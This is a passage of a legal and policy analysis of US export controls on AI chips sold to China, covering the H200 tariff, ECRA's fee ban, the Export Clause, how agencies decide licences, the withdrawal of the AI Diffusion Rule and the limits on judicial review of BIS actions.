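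Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At roughly $15,000 each, the price implied by an estimate that HotHardware cites, they would be worth about $9 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the licensed sales Nvidia reported, so either the number is too high or many of the chips are not part of those sales.

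### Fees, taxes, tariffs and licence conditions

A fee is a charge for something the government does for the payer, such as processing an application. A tax is a compulsory payment that raises revenue and need not correspond to any service. A tariff, or customs duty, is a tax on goods crossing a border, nearly always imports. A licence condition is something the holder must do to use the licence. Most conditions, such as laboratory testing, involve no payment to the government.

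What the government calls a charge matters because ECRA allows license conditions but bans certain fees, Section 232 allows tariffs on imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Courts also look at how the charge works.

The August 2025 arrangement is hard to classify. The companies were paying for permission, as with a fee, but the amount rose with their revenue, as with a tax. Although both companies agreed to it, calling it a voluntary contract would not be very convincing, because neither could lawfully make the sales without the licence. The arrangement also had no obvious statutory basis, since ECRA's power to set licence conditions does not clearly include a power to raise money.

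The 2026 version at least has the form of a tariff, so the government can cite a statute that allows tariffs.

### A $100 million shipment

Suppose Nvidia sells H200s to an approved internet company in Shanghai for $100 million, and customs officers accept that figure as the chips' value.

1. **Before the chips leave Taiwan.** To get the easier review, Nvidia applies to export the chips from the United States and commits to having them tested there. ECRA bars BIS from charging a fee for handling the application.
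2. **When BIS decides.** It can grant the licence with conditions, such as the cap on the number of chips and the screening of remote users.
3. **When the chips land in California.** Customs officers collect $25 million. They need Section 232 for this, since ECRA gives them no power to impose a tariff.
4. **At the laboratory.** An independent company tests a sample from the batch. Its bill is a private charge and raises none of these legal questions.
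5. **When the chips leave for Shanghai.** The Export Clause of the Constitution plainly forbids a tax at this stage. The dispute is about whether it also forbids the $25 million that Nvidia paid on arrival.
6. **In China.** If Chinese officials turn the chips away, Nvidia does not get the $25 million back.

A company that imports goods and then re-exports them can normally recover 99 percent of the duty through a refund called drawback, which here would be $24.75 million. Trump's proclamation rules out drawback, as his steel and aluminium tariffs did. But most imported steel stays in the United States, while these H200s are imported mainly to be re-exported.

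Companies may also be able to avoid the duty, which applies to goods "entered for consumption", meaning released into the American market. A company can usually bring foreign goods into a foreign trade zone, a supervised site inside the country, and export them again without making that kind of entry. The White House made the duty payable on covered chips in a zone once an importer enters them for consumption, but chips bound for Shanghai might never be entered that way. Nvidia nevertheless treats the tariff as unavoidable. If BIS refused licences to companies that used a zone, the payment would look much more like the price of a licence.

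### Whether the tariff adjusts imports

The government's authority for the tariff is Section 232's power to "adjust the imports" of a product. In 1975 President Ford used it to put a fee, starting at $1 a barrel, on imported oil, because he wanted the country to rely less on foreign suppliers. Several states and utility companies argued that the law let him limit only quantities. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), reasoning that a fee affects imports as directly as a quota does, by changing their price. But it called its holding limited and warned that the law did not necessarily authorize every action with "even a remote impact on imports".

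*Algonquin* strongly supports the government's position because the chip tariff is a charge that customs officers collect on an imported product. Commerce also found that AI chips threaten security when importing them "does not contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain", and chips headed for China make no such contribution. The Congressional Research Service adds that a company could avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States, and encouraging domestic production is an ordinary aim of Section 232.

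Some American buyers may also have to pay the tariff, because the data centre exemption covers only sites with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load. A large bank that imported H200s for a 20-megawatt data centre would apparently owe it unless another exemption applied or Commerce created one.

Opponents can reply that the tariff does nothing about the problem Commerce identified, American dependence on foreign chips. The United States fully manufactures only about a tenth of the chips it needs, and keeping out an H200 that spends a few days in a Californian laboratory would not reduce that dependence. If the tariff reduced these imports, as Ford's fee was supposed to reduce oil imports, China would simply get fewer chips.

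The chips also enter the United States largely because the government's own rule requires them to be tested there. BIS explained why the laboratory had to be independent of the chip's seller, but not why an American laboratory could not do the tests in Taiwan. Trump announced the 25 percent charge two weeks before Commerce finished its Section 232 report. The Congressional Research Service suggests that, on these facts, a critic could say the government was "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

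The government would probably still win on Section 232 alone. Judges have usually deferred to presidents' reasons for using it, and the unanimous *Algonquin* decision interpreted the same words. The critics' best argument is that the chip tariff is the remote case the Court warned about, because its target is a later sale to another country. They could also rely on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

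A wider tariff would make the government's case easier. The proclamation envisaged a second phase with significant duties on many more chips, and required Commerce to report by 1 July on the market for data centre chips so that Trump could reconsider the exemptions. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that no results had been published by late August. On 26 November the Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the United States had still not announced the broader rates (*半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*).

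### Whether the tariff is a forbidden licence fee

ECRA bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for a licence. No court appears to have interpreted this ban, so arguments about what it covers start from the text.

Opponents stress the words "in connection with", which are broader than "for". They argue that Congress would have achieved little if officials could evade the ban by collecting the money under another statute. The tariff and the easier licence policy began on the same day, for much the same chips, after the president announced them as one deal. To get the easier review for chips made in Taiwan, Nvidia must commit to bringing them to the United States, where it owes the tariff. It would be odd if BIS could not charge $100 to process Nvidia's application but the government could collect $25 million because BIS granted it.

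The government can argue that the ban keeps BIS from charging companies to use the licensing system and leaves ordinary customs duties alone. Congress banned fees connected with the submission, processing or consideration of an application, and did not mention later charges on the goods. Nvidia can apply with a promise to have the chips tested before export, so BIS may finish considering the application before any chips land in California, and Nvidia owes nothing if BIS refuses. The tariff also does not match the licence policy exactly, since it would not apply to chips made in Arizona, and an H100 could qualify for the easier review without being subject to it.

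This reading is reasonable for a tariff that would exist without the licence policy. It is less persuasive here because few buyers other than exporters to China seem likely to pay the tariff. The government could win if a court looked only at the ban's wording, but it could easily lose if the court asked why the tariff exists.

The 15 percent arrangement was more vulnerable to a legal challenge. If officials would approve H20 sales only after the companies promised to share their revenue, the promise was part of how officials considered the applications. The government could reply that the companies owed the money only after a sale, but it would have had no separate tariff law to cite.

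### The constitutional ban on taxing exports

The Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress could amend Section 232 or ECRA to allow the chip arrangement, but under the Clause it could not authorise an export tax. Congress could also block the arrangement, and one bill requiring congressional approval of chip licences might do so.

The Supreme Court has enforced the clause strictly. *United States v. IBM* (1996) concerned a general tax on insurance policies issued by foreign companies, which IBM contested only for policies that insured goods on their way abroad. The Court held that the government cannot tax goods in export transit, even through a tax that does not single out exports, and that taxing their insurance was too close to taxing the goods. However, the government may tax an exporter's overall income, and it may tax goods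 before their export journey begins, as long as it does not tax them because they are going abroad.

Opponents of the chip tariff therefore need to show that the H200s are already being exported when they land in California, or that the duty applies because of where they are going next. The facts support both arguments. The buyer is in Shanghai, BIS has approved or is considering the export, and the chips stop in California so that they can be exported. If Nvidia sent the same chips to a large data centre in Texas, it would owe no duty.

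The government answers that the charge is an import duty, payable when the goods arrive, and that the Export Clause does not forbid import duties. The tariff law that Congress passed in 1789 gives this argument some support. It refunded all but 1 percent of the duty on most foreign goods that merchants re-exported within a year, but refunded nothing on some spirits. If Congress could keep the duty on re-exported rum in 1789, the government can argue, it can keep the duty on re-exported chips now. But Congress justified the 1 percent deduction by the cost of handling the goods, which suggests that it wanted to avoid taxing re-exports. The rum merchants also chose to bring their goods to America, whereas BIS makes sending the chips through the United States a condition of the easier review.

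An exception for user fees does not help the government much. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Supreme Court allowed a small charge for stamps on tobacco packed for export because the charge paid for a system to prevent fraud. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour maintenance charge on exports, set at 0.125 percent of the cargo's value. The Court unanimously held that the charge was a tax, not a user fee as the government claimed, because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour.

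The chip tariff has the same defect. The tariff on a $100 million shipment is ten times the tariff on a $10 million one, although a laboratory may do almost the same work on a sample from each. A private laboratory does the testing, not the government. The government could probably charge exporters what it spends on checking the results, but that would be far less than the $25 million due on the larger shipment.

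The Export Clause is the most serious threat to the tariff on China-bound chips. A broader chip tariff would not remove that threat, because the *IBM* decision also protects goods in export transit from general taxes. The government would still have to persuade a court that the chips were imports, and not yet exports in transit, when they landed.

The August 2025 arrangement might have avoided this problem. If Nvidia shipped H20s directly from Taiwan to China, the chips never left any American state, and the words "exported from any State" would not naturally cover them. Routing the H200 through the United States gave the government an import it could tax under Section 232, but it also made the onward shipment an export from an American state.

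### Why the companies that pay have not sued

Nvidia paid the tariff and could not recover it from its customers, so it is the obvious company to challenge the tariff. But a challenge in the third quarter of 2026 would have put at risk the licences that made the sales possible. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government could deny the licences if a court ruled that it could not collect the 25 percent.

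Nvidia has a strong incentive not to sue. Its average gross margin is about 75 percent, so H200s that sell for $100 million might cost it $25 million to make. After paying the $25 million tariff, it would still have about $50 million. If it won a lawsuit that ended the licences, it would avoid the tariff but lose the sale. Since November Nvidia has had less to lose in China, because it no longer ships these chips there. But it still needs licences for many sales in Southeast Asia under the remote access rule, so a dispute with the government over past duties would come at an awkward time.

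An importer that owes the tariff but does not depend on an export licence, such as the bank with a 20-megawatt data centre, might be a better plaintiff. But because the bank would not be exporting anything, it could not easily use ECRA's fee ban or the Export Clause. That would leave the Section 232 argument, on which the government is strongest. Commerce could also end the dispute by exempting the bank's use of the chips.

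In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court, arguing that ECRA prohibits the government from requiring payments in connection with an export licence. They asked to see company records and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. Delaware law allows shareholders to inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing by directors. The court does not appear to have ruled.

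If the shareholders won, the documents might show what officials demanded in 2025 and whether Nvidia's board had legal advice about it. The shareholders could then try to sue the directors on the company's behalf, and a judge might have to decide what the fee ban means. The directors would still have a good defence. Congress worded the ban as a limit on charging a fee, which the government does, so the directors could argue that Nvidia broke no law by paying one.

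## Who in the US government decides, and in what legal form

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, but BIS did not change its licensing policy until mid-January, and Nvidia still needed licences after that. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explained in a May 2026 decision reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026) that ECRA gives the power over exports to the president but directs him to use it mainly through Commerce. A president can therefore decide the policy in a speech, but the speech alone does not allow an exporter to ship.

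### The agencies and their votes

Within Commerce, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler runs BIS and answers to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS staff work out which products a proposed control would cover, and Commerce's lawyers advise on whether ECRA allows it. If another department's lawyers disagree, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can settle the question for the executive branch.

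When Commerce and the three departments it must consult (State, Defense and Energy) cannot agree, the National Security Council, the president's forum for coordinating security policy, can take over the decision. The White House budget office also reviews important regulations before publication.

For licence applications, an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995 sets out what happens when the departments disagree:

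1. State, Defense and Energy have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal.
2. If the recommendations conflict, officials from the four departments meet as the Operating Committee. Its chair, who comes from Commerce, decides.
3. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote.
4. A further appeal goes to a board of cabinet secretaries, which also votes.
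5. The last appeal is to the president.

The departments must resolve an application or send it to the president within 90 days. Commerce has the advantage at first because the other departments have to appeal its decision, but they can outvote it at the next two stages. The order sets no such deadline for writing a rule. If Defense wants a new chip threshold and Commerce does not, Defense has to persuade Commerce or go to the White House.

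A different committee controls the Entity List. It adds companies by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. Commerce chairs the committee. State, Defense and Energy are also members, and Treasury joins when appropriate.

### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

The Entity List procedure came under public scrutiny in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence that it had.

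Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 13 November that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. "Commerce has the pen," he added, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If Treasury had a vote, then Treasury, State and Defense would have held three of the committee's five votes, a majority. The committee therefore probably never voted, or Commerce did not act on the result.

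Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, cite unnamed officials who said Lutnick had resisted action against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Kessler reportedly told other agencies that the decision belonged to the secretary. Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room. Commerce finally listed Megaspeed and several linked companies on 23 November. These were its first additions since October 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*.

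By then the White House had bypassed Commerce on a larger question. On 15 November, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal about the company's ties to Megaspeed, BIS released the rule on renting out computing power. BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule this way and that coordination may have broken down, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*.

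The rule still went out in Kessler's name. The Treasury cannot issue export regulations under ECRA, and a Treasury secretary has no authority to give Commerce orders. The president does, and the National Security Council works for him, so the direction was lawful if it came from him. Affected companies must still send their comments, questions and licence applications to an agency that has publicly said it did not write the rule.

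### Five forms a decision can take

Once officials have agreed on a policy, they still have to choose how to put it into effect. The main options differ in whom they bind:

| Form | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | Gives BIS's reading of the rules for one company's facts; creates no new requirement |
| "Is informed" letter | Creates a licence requirement, but only for the company that receives it |
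| Guidance or FAQ | Explains how BIS reads the rules; creates no new requirement |
| Interim final rule | Binds everyone from its effective date; BIS takes comments afterwards |
| Non-enforcement announcement | Leaves the rule on the books while officials stop applying it |

A company that asks for an advisory opinion and follows it has good evidence that it acted in good faith. Other companies that rely on the published version risk that their facts differ or that BIS will change its position, as it did on cloud computing. Guidance also matters because many export violations depend on what the seller knew, and a seller that ignored a published warning will struggle to plead ignorance.

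An interim final rule is the strongest form because it can bind the whole industry on the day BIS publishes it. BIS can do this because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to propose a rule first.

A non-enforcement announcement is the least secure basis for a shipment. The government generally has five years to seek a penalty, so a later administration could in principle penalize a sale that the current one had promised to ignore. The seller would have a strong argument that the penalty was unfair, but it would have no licence to cite in its defence.

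### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

The EAR let BIS inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a prohibited use or user, such as a weapons programme or a military end user. A senior BIS official can do this orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days. The procedure suits cases where the government has intelligence about one suspicious buyer and does not want to publish it.

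In August 2022 BIS used it for a whole class of products. Nvidia's A100 was then below every threshold at which selling a chip to an ordinary commercial buyer in China required a licence. On 26 August the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, citing the risk of military use. The requirement also covered any later Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. AMD received a similar notice covering its MI250.

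Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of Chinese sales in that quarter were at risk. Within a week, the government had allowed it to keep developing the H100 in China and to fill orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year. Six weeks after the letters, BIS published the October 2022 rule, which applied the same two measures, computing performance and connection speed, to every exporter. The letters had in effect imposed an early version of the rule on the two companies that mattered most.

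The April 2025 letter on the H20 filled a different kind of gap. BIS already had a rule, but the H20 fell just below its thresholds, which did not cover memory bandwidth. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. It cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer.

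Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. AMD, whose MI308 also needed a licence, warned of a charge of up to $800 million. BIS did not turn the H20 restriction into a general rule, so the restriction was easy to reverse in the summer, when the administration decided to approve sales in return for a share of the revenue.

The legal basis for the letters is fairly strong, since ECRA does not confine them to listed items. The objection is that BIS has used them to regulate products. A letter about one doubtful customer depends on facts that only the government may know, but a letter covering all sales of a chip to China is a list control that binds two companies. A third company that makes the same kind of chip may not know the control exists. The public learned about these letters because Nvidia and AMD disclosed them to shareholders,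 and a private company might not have disclosed them at all.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Earlier rules had mainly covered countries the United States considered a security concern. This one required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions that let most trade with close allies continue.

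The exceptions produced three groups of countries. Companies in the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy with few limits. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country had a quota of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, which approved data centre operators could exceed. Ten European Union members were in the favoured group and 17, including Poland, were not.

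The rule also required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not released the weights publicly. Exporters had to treat some training of such models for foreign customers as a warning sign that the weights might end up in a prohibited destination.

The legal claim behind this was that ECRA covers exports of items subject to US jurisdiction and does not limit controls to hostile countries, so BIS could require a licence for exports to Warsaw as well as to Shanghai. The harder question was whether controls on friendly countries were necessary, as ECRA's statement of policy requires. BIS justified them by the risk that chips would reach China through third countries. Industry and several allied governments objected strongly. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025,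 and the Trump administration acted before then.

On 13 May Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised to repeal the rule formally and replace it. Commerce wrote in the web version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one. It later told the GAO that it had only begun the process. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, although nobody was applying it.

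Withdrawing a rule this way can disable other rules that depend on it. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Kessler that non-enforcement had removed the worldwide licence requirement behind the foundry presumption and reopened the route by which Huawei had obtained chips from TSMC. She used a provision of ECRA that entitles her to information BIS has obtained under the regulations, and asked for that information by 7 August. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) gives her argument in full.

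### Whether a press release can be a rule

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has a limited time to cancel the rule through a fast-track vote. Commerce had not treated its press release as a rule, and the GAO received a request to decide whether it was one.

Commerce argued that the press release was not final because it was only the first step towards a formal repeal. It also argued that it had merely told the public how it intended to use its enforcement discretion, and pointed to earlier cases in which the GAO had treated changes in enforcement as internal procedure.

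In its answer of 12 May 2026, the GAO accepted that the repeal planned in the press release was unfinished and not yet open to review. But it concluded that the instruction not to enforce was a rule, because it applied to every exporter immediately and Commerce had identified no further step that might change it. Commerce should therefore have sent it to Congress, the GAO found.

The hardest question was whether the policy was a matter of agency procedure, which the act exempts unless it substantially affects outsiders. In 2018 the GAO had found a Justice Department order to prosecute everyone who crossed the border illegally exempt, because it changed the government's priorities but not migrants' legal duties. It had also found a temporary easing of penalties on student borrowers exempt, because they still owed their payments. The GAO saw Commerce's announcement as different because Commerce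 was "operating as though the rule has been rescinded". Exporters no longer had to apply for the licences or file the reports that the rule required.

This reasoning is persuasive, but the distinction is imperfect because an exporter's duty to get a licence formally remained, much like a student's duty to repay. The better reason for treating the cases differently is that Commerce did not intend anyone to comply later, while the student borrowers had been told to expect the bills.

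The practical effect was limited because a GAO decision does not cancel an agency's action, and the president could have vetoed a resolution by Congress to overturn the policy. Warren had the text printed in the Record on 18 May, a step that the Senate has treated in other cases as starting the period for a fast-track vote. Congress does not appear to have overturned the policy. Overturning it would have cancelled the promise not to enforce Biden's rule, leaving exporters subject to that rule.

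The decision also makes "is informed" letters more attractive to an agency that wants to avoid Congress, because the act exempts rules that apply to one identified company and its particular circumstances. A letter to Nvidia is probably exempt, even if it stops more trade than a rule addressed to everyone.

### The disputed gap for Chinese-owned buyers

Two and a half weeks after the GAO decision, uncertainty over what Commerce had suspended became a political problem. For some chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers abroad into its new worldwide system. When Commerce stopped enforcing that system, compliance staff had to work out whether the old requirement still applied.

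An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington on 29 May 2026. Its writer alleged that nothing now prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS responded on 31 May with guidance stating that the 2023 requirement had never stopped applying. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) explains that, in BIS's view, the pause covered only the requirements that the Diffusion Rule had added, such as licences for destinations that had not needed them before.

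In the week after the guidance, administration officials were still disputing whether their own policy had left a gap and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but only about a year passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance.

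BIS has the better case on the legal text. The published regulations never let a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buy a Blackwell chip without a licence. The 2023 rule required one, and so did the Diffusion Rule, which required one almost everywhere. The dispute is about what Commerce had promised not to enforce. The companies have a reasonable argument there, because Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and did not list the parts that still applied. The GAO described that announcement as suspending the rule's licensing requirements and did not mention an exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

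BIS also directed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. A distributor that had sold to such a subsidiary in September 2025 therefore had to decide whether to report a sale it might have thought BIS had agreed to ignore. BIS was more lenient with data centres, saying that genuine operators already using the chips could keep using and servicing them "until further notice" if they otherwise followed the rules. In November, BIS gave that notice to operators with large Chinese customers, allowing them 90 days to obtain a licence.

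### Formal withdrawal

The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. According to Holland & Knight, BIS deleted the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the approval system for data centres and the exceptions for allied buyers and small orders. Morrison Foerster notes that it kept an exception that helps companies manufacture advanced chips. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips also survived, so the AI Diffusion Rule had a lasting effect on US jurisdiction even though no one had enforced it.

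BIS wrote in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is fair for the main licensing requirements, because Commerce withdrew its support for the rule two days before they were due to apply. But it leaves out that companies had to guess in the meantime which older requirements still applied.

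### What informality gains and costs

Letters have the advantage of speed and secrecy. If BIS had announced in August 2022 that it planned to restrict the A100 in October, Chinese buyers would have had six weeks to stockpile. A letter also lets officials test a restriction on a few companies and correct it before applying it to everyone. But recipients can lose a market overnight without a chance to comment. This is easier to justify when a published rule follows soon, as in 2022, than when a letter stands alone for months, as with the H20.

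The case for the non-enforcement announcement is weaker. Commerce told the GAO that it had to protect industry from the rule's harmful effects and keep the United States ahead in AI. It did need to act before 15 May 2025, but it could have published a short rule delaying the compliance date, because ECRA lets BIS change its rules without advance notice. BIS did something similar with its rule on companies owned by listed firms, which it suspended until 9 November 2026. It then published a final rule extending the suspension to 10 January 2027, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) describes, so exporters knew exactly which rule was on hold and for how long. The press release on the Diffusion Rule saved Commerce perhaps a few days of drafting, and mostly let it put off deciding what would replace the rule.

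Lawyers for exporters have criticized the result most sharply. National Law Review compared the 2025 announcement to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one. Greenberg Traurig described "industry-wide confusion" and warned that companies could have broken the law without knowing it.

Members of Congress have complained more about delay. Warren objected that BIS had left a known gap open for more than a year while promising a replacement. When Commerce listed Megaspeed, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain why it took so long, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell called for a wider investigation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the remote access rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

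These complaints support different conclusions. A faster Entity List decision would have pleased the senators without making the law less certain, because a published listing tells every exporter whom it needs a licence to supply. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company whose Singapore subsidiary Commerce listed alongside Megaspeed, called the listing erroneous and said it would seek "all legal avenues" to protect its rights.

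## What courts will review

ECRA leaves Alibaba few ways to contest its subsidiary's listing in court. Congress exempted nearly everything BIS does under the statute from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. As a result, a judge may never rule on a company's claim that BIS misread ECRA, even if the claim is strong.

### The exemption in section 4821

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the ordinary rules for federal agencies. An agency must usually publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and explain its final choice. A company harmed by the rule can then ask a court to cancel it on the grounds that it is arbitrary, lacks evidence or goes beyond the statute.

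Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under ECRA from most of the APA, including the notice-and-comment procedure (section 553), the rules for formal hearings and the chapter on judicial review (sections 701 to 706). BIS therefore did not have to propose the remote access rule before issuing it, and a data centre operator cannot use the APA to argue that BIS had no evidence for a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

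The exemption does not cover civil penalties or the rules against joining foreign boycotts. Section 4821 also requires the president to tell two congressional committees in advance about changes to the EAR and explain the reasons for them. BIS has no legal duty to explain the changes to exporters.

The exemption does not cover actions under other statutes. TikTok's owner could sue under the APA in 2020 because Commerce had acted under IEEPA. If BIS had to rely on IEEPA to defend a chip rule, courts might apply ordinary APA review to that part of its case.

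### Claims that remain

Courts assume Congress did not mean to block constitutional claims unless it clearly said so, and section 4821 mentions only the APA. An exporter could still argue, for example, that BIS had denied it due process. But exporters have no settled right to ship a controlled product, and foreign companies without property or a presence in the United States generally cannot claim due process.

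Judges sometimes reject the government's security claims under other laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation". But a divided appeals court panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude the company's models, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider.

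A company can also wait for the government to enforce a rule and then argue that the rule is invalid, as Spawr Optical Research did when prosecutors charged it over the laser mirrors. In a civil case, Commerce must offer a formal hearing before it imposes a penalty, and on the usual reading the company can then go to court. The company might also cite *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission have a right to a jury when the agency seeks civil penalties. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that the decision has no explicit national security exception. The government could reply that Congress has long let agencies decide foreign trade disputes without juries.

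To use this route, a company has to break the rule first, risking a large civil penalty and, if it acted wilfully, prison for its managers. Most companies settle instead. FedEx paid $370,000 and later $500,000 over unlicensed shipments, and in both settlements it gave up the right to go to court.

FedEx then tried the remaining route, a claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. Such claims are older than the APA. The main precedent is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which a labour board had put professional and non-professional staff in one bargaining unit without a vote by the professionals, which the statute prohibited. The Supreme Court let a judge intervene even though the ordinary review provisions did not apply.

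In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx asked the D.C. Circuit to rule that BIS could not hold it liable for "aiding and abetting" an illegal export that it did not know about. FedEx argued that because Congress had withdrawn only APA review, judges should simply ask whether BIS had exceeded the statute. The court instead required an "extreme" error, such as defying a specific statutory command. It found none, because ECRA's civil provision does not require knowledge. It also held that judges owe the executive special deference on export controls.

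Two years later the D.C. Circuit (2024) set aside a $1 million fine on Amazon for aiding illegal imports of plant and animal products, reasoning that liability for aiding generally requires conscious participation. The Agriculture Department had relied on much the same words as in FedEx's case, "aid, abet, cause, or induce". The two statutes have different histories, and Amazon also had ordinary judicial review, which FedEx did not.

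### Changji Esquel v. Raimondo

Changji Esquel Textile runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the region where the US government says China imprisons Uyghurs and subjects them to forced labour. In July 2020 Commerce added Changji and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List, saying that Changji used forced labour involving Muslim minorities. Changji denied this and asked Commerce to reconsider. In 2021 the company and its parent sued and asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the listing during the case.

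Their main argument relied on section 4813(a)(2), the paragraph of ECRA that creates the list. It requires Commerce to list foreign persons who pose a threat, following the policy in section 4811(2)(A). Paragraph (A) covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in paragraph (D). The companies argued that Commerce could not list anyone on human rights grounds because Congress had referred to (A) and not (D).

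The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) applied the test from the FedEx case, which the court had decided 11 days earlier. A plaintiff must show three things:

1. Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review. ECRA passes, because it rules out only review under the APA.
2. The plaintiff has no other procedure for raising the claim.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

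Changji failed on the third. The judges relied on the last of Commerce's powers in section 4813, which permits "any other action" that is necessary to carry out the statute and that no other law prohibits. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, so a listing on that ground carries out the statute. The paragraph on the Entity List neither authorises nor forbids such a listing. Changji's lawyers had also conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers, which made it hard to argue that using the existing list for the same purpose was unlawful.

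The companies then invoked the usual rules for reading statutes, such as the rule that mentioning one thing implies excluding others. The court considered that rule weak against any agency and even weaker in an *ultra vires* case. The companies also pointed to a bill that would have added human rights abuses to paragraph (A), arguing that Congress would not need it if Commerce already had the power. The court rejected this argument because Congress might simply want to settle the dispute, and because an unenacted bill cannot create a clear prohibition in an older law. Opponents of the remote access rule will get the same answer if they rely on the Remote Access Security Act.

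BIS's regulations require "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, and Changji argued that Commerce had given none. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever be *ultra vires*, and said it would not examine the evidence in any case. In July 2022 it upheld the refusal of an injunction, formally deciding only that Changji was unlikely to win.

Changji's reading of the Entity List paragraph was natural, and a court that had to choose the better interpretation might have accepted it. The decision gives BIS considerable discretion over chips, because the power to take "any other action" is not limited to human rights. The ruling also weakens Alibaba's case if it claims that Commerce got the facts wrong, because the court refused to hear that kind of argument.

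### The Supreme Court's remarks in 2025

In 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed the D.C. Circuit's strict approach in a case about a licence for a private nuclear waste storage site in West Texas. Texas and the company Fasken objected to the licence. They had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, so they could not use the normal route to court and instead argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acted *ultra vires*.

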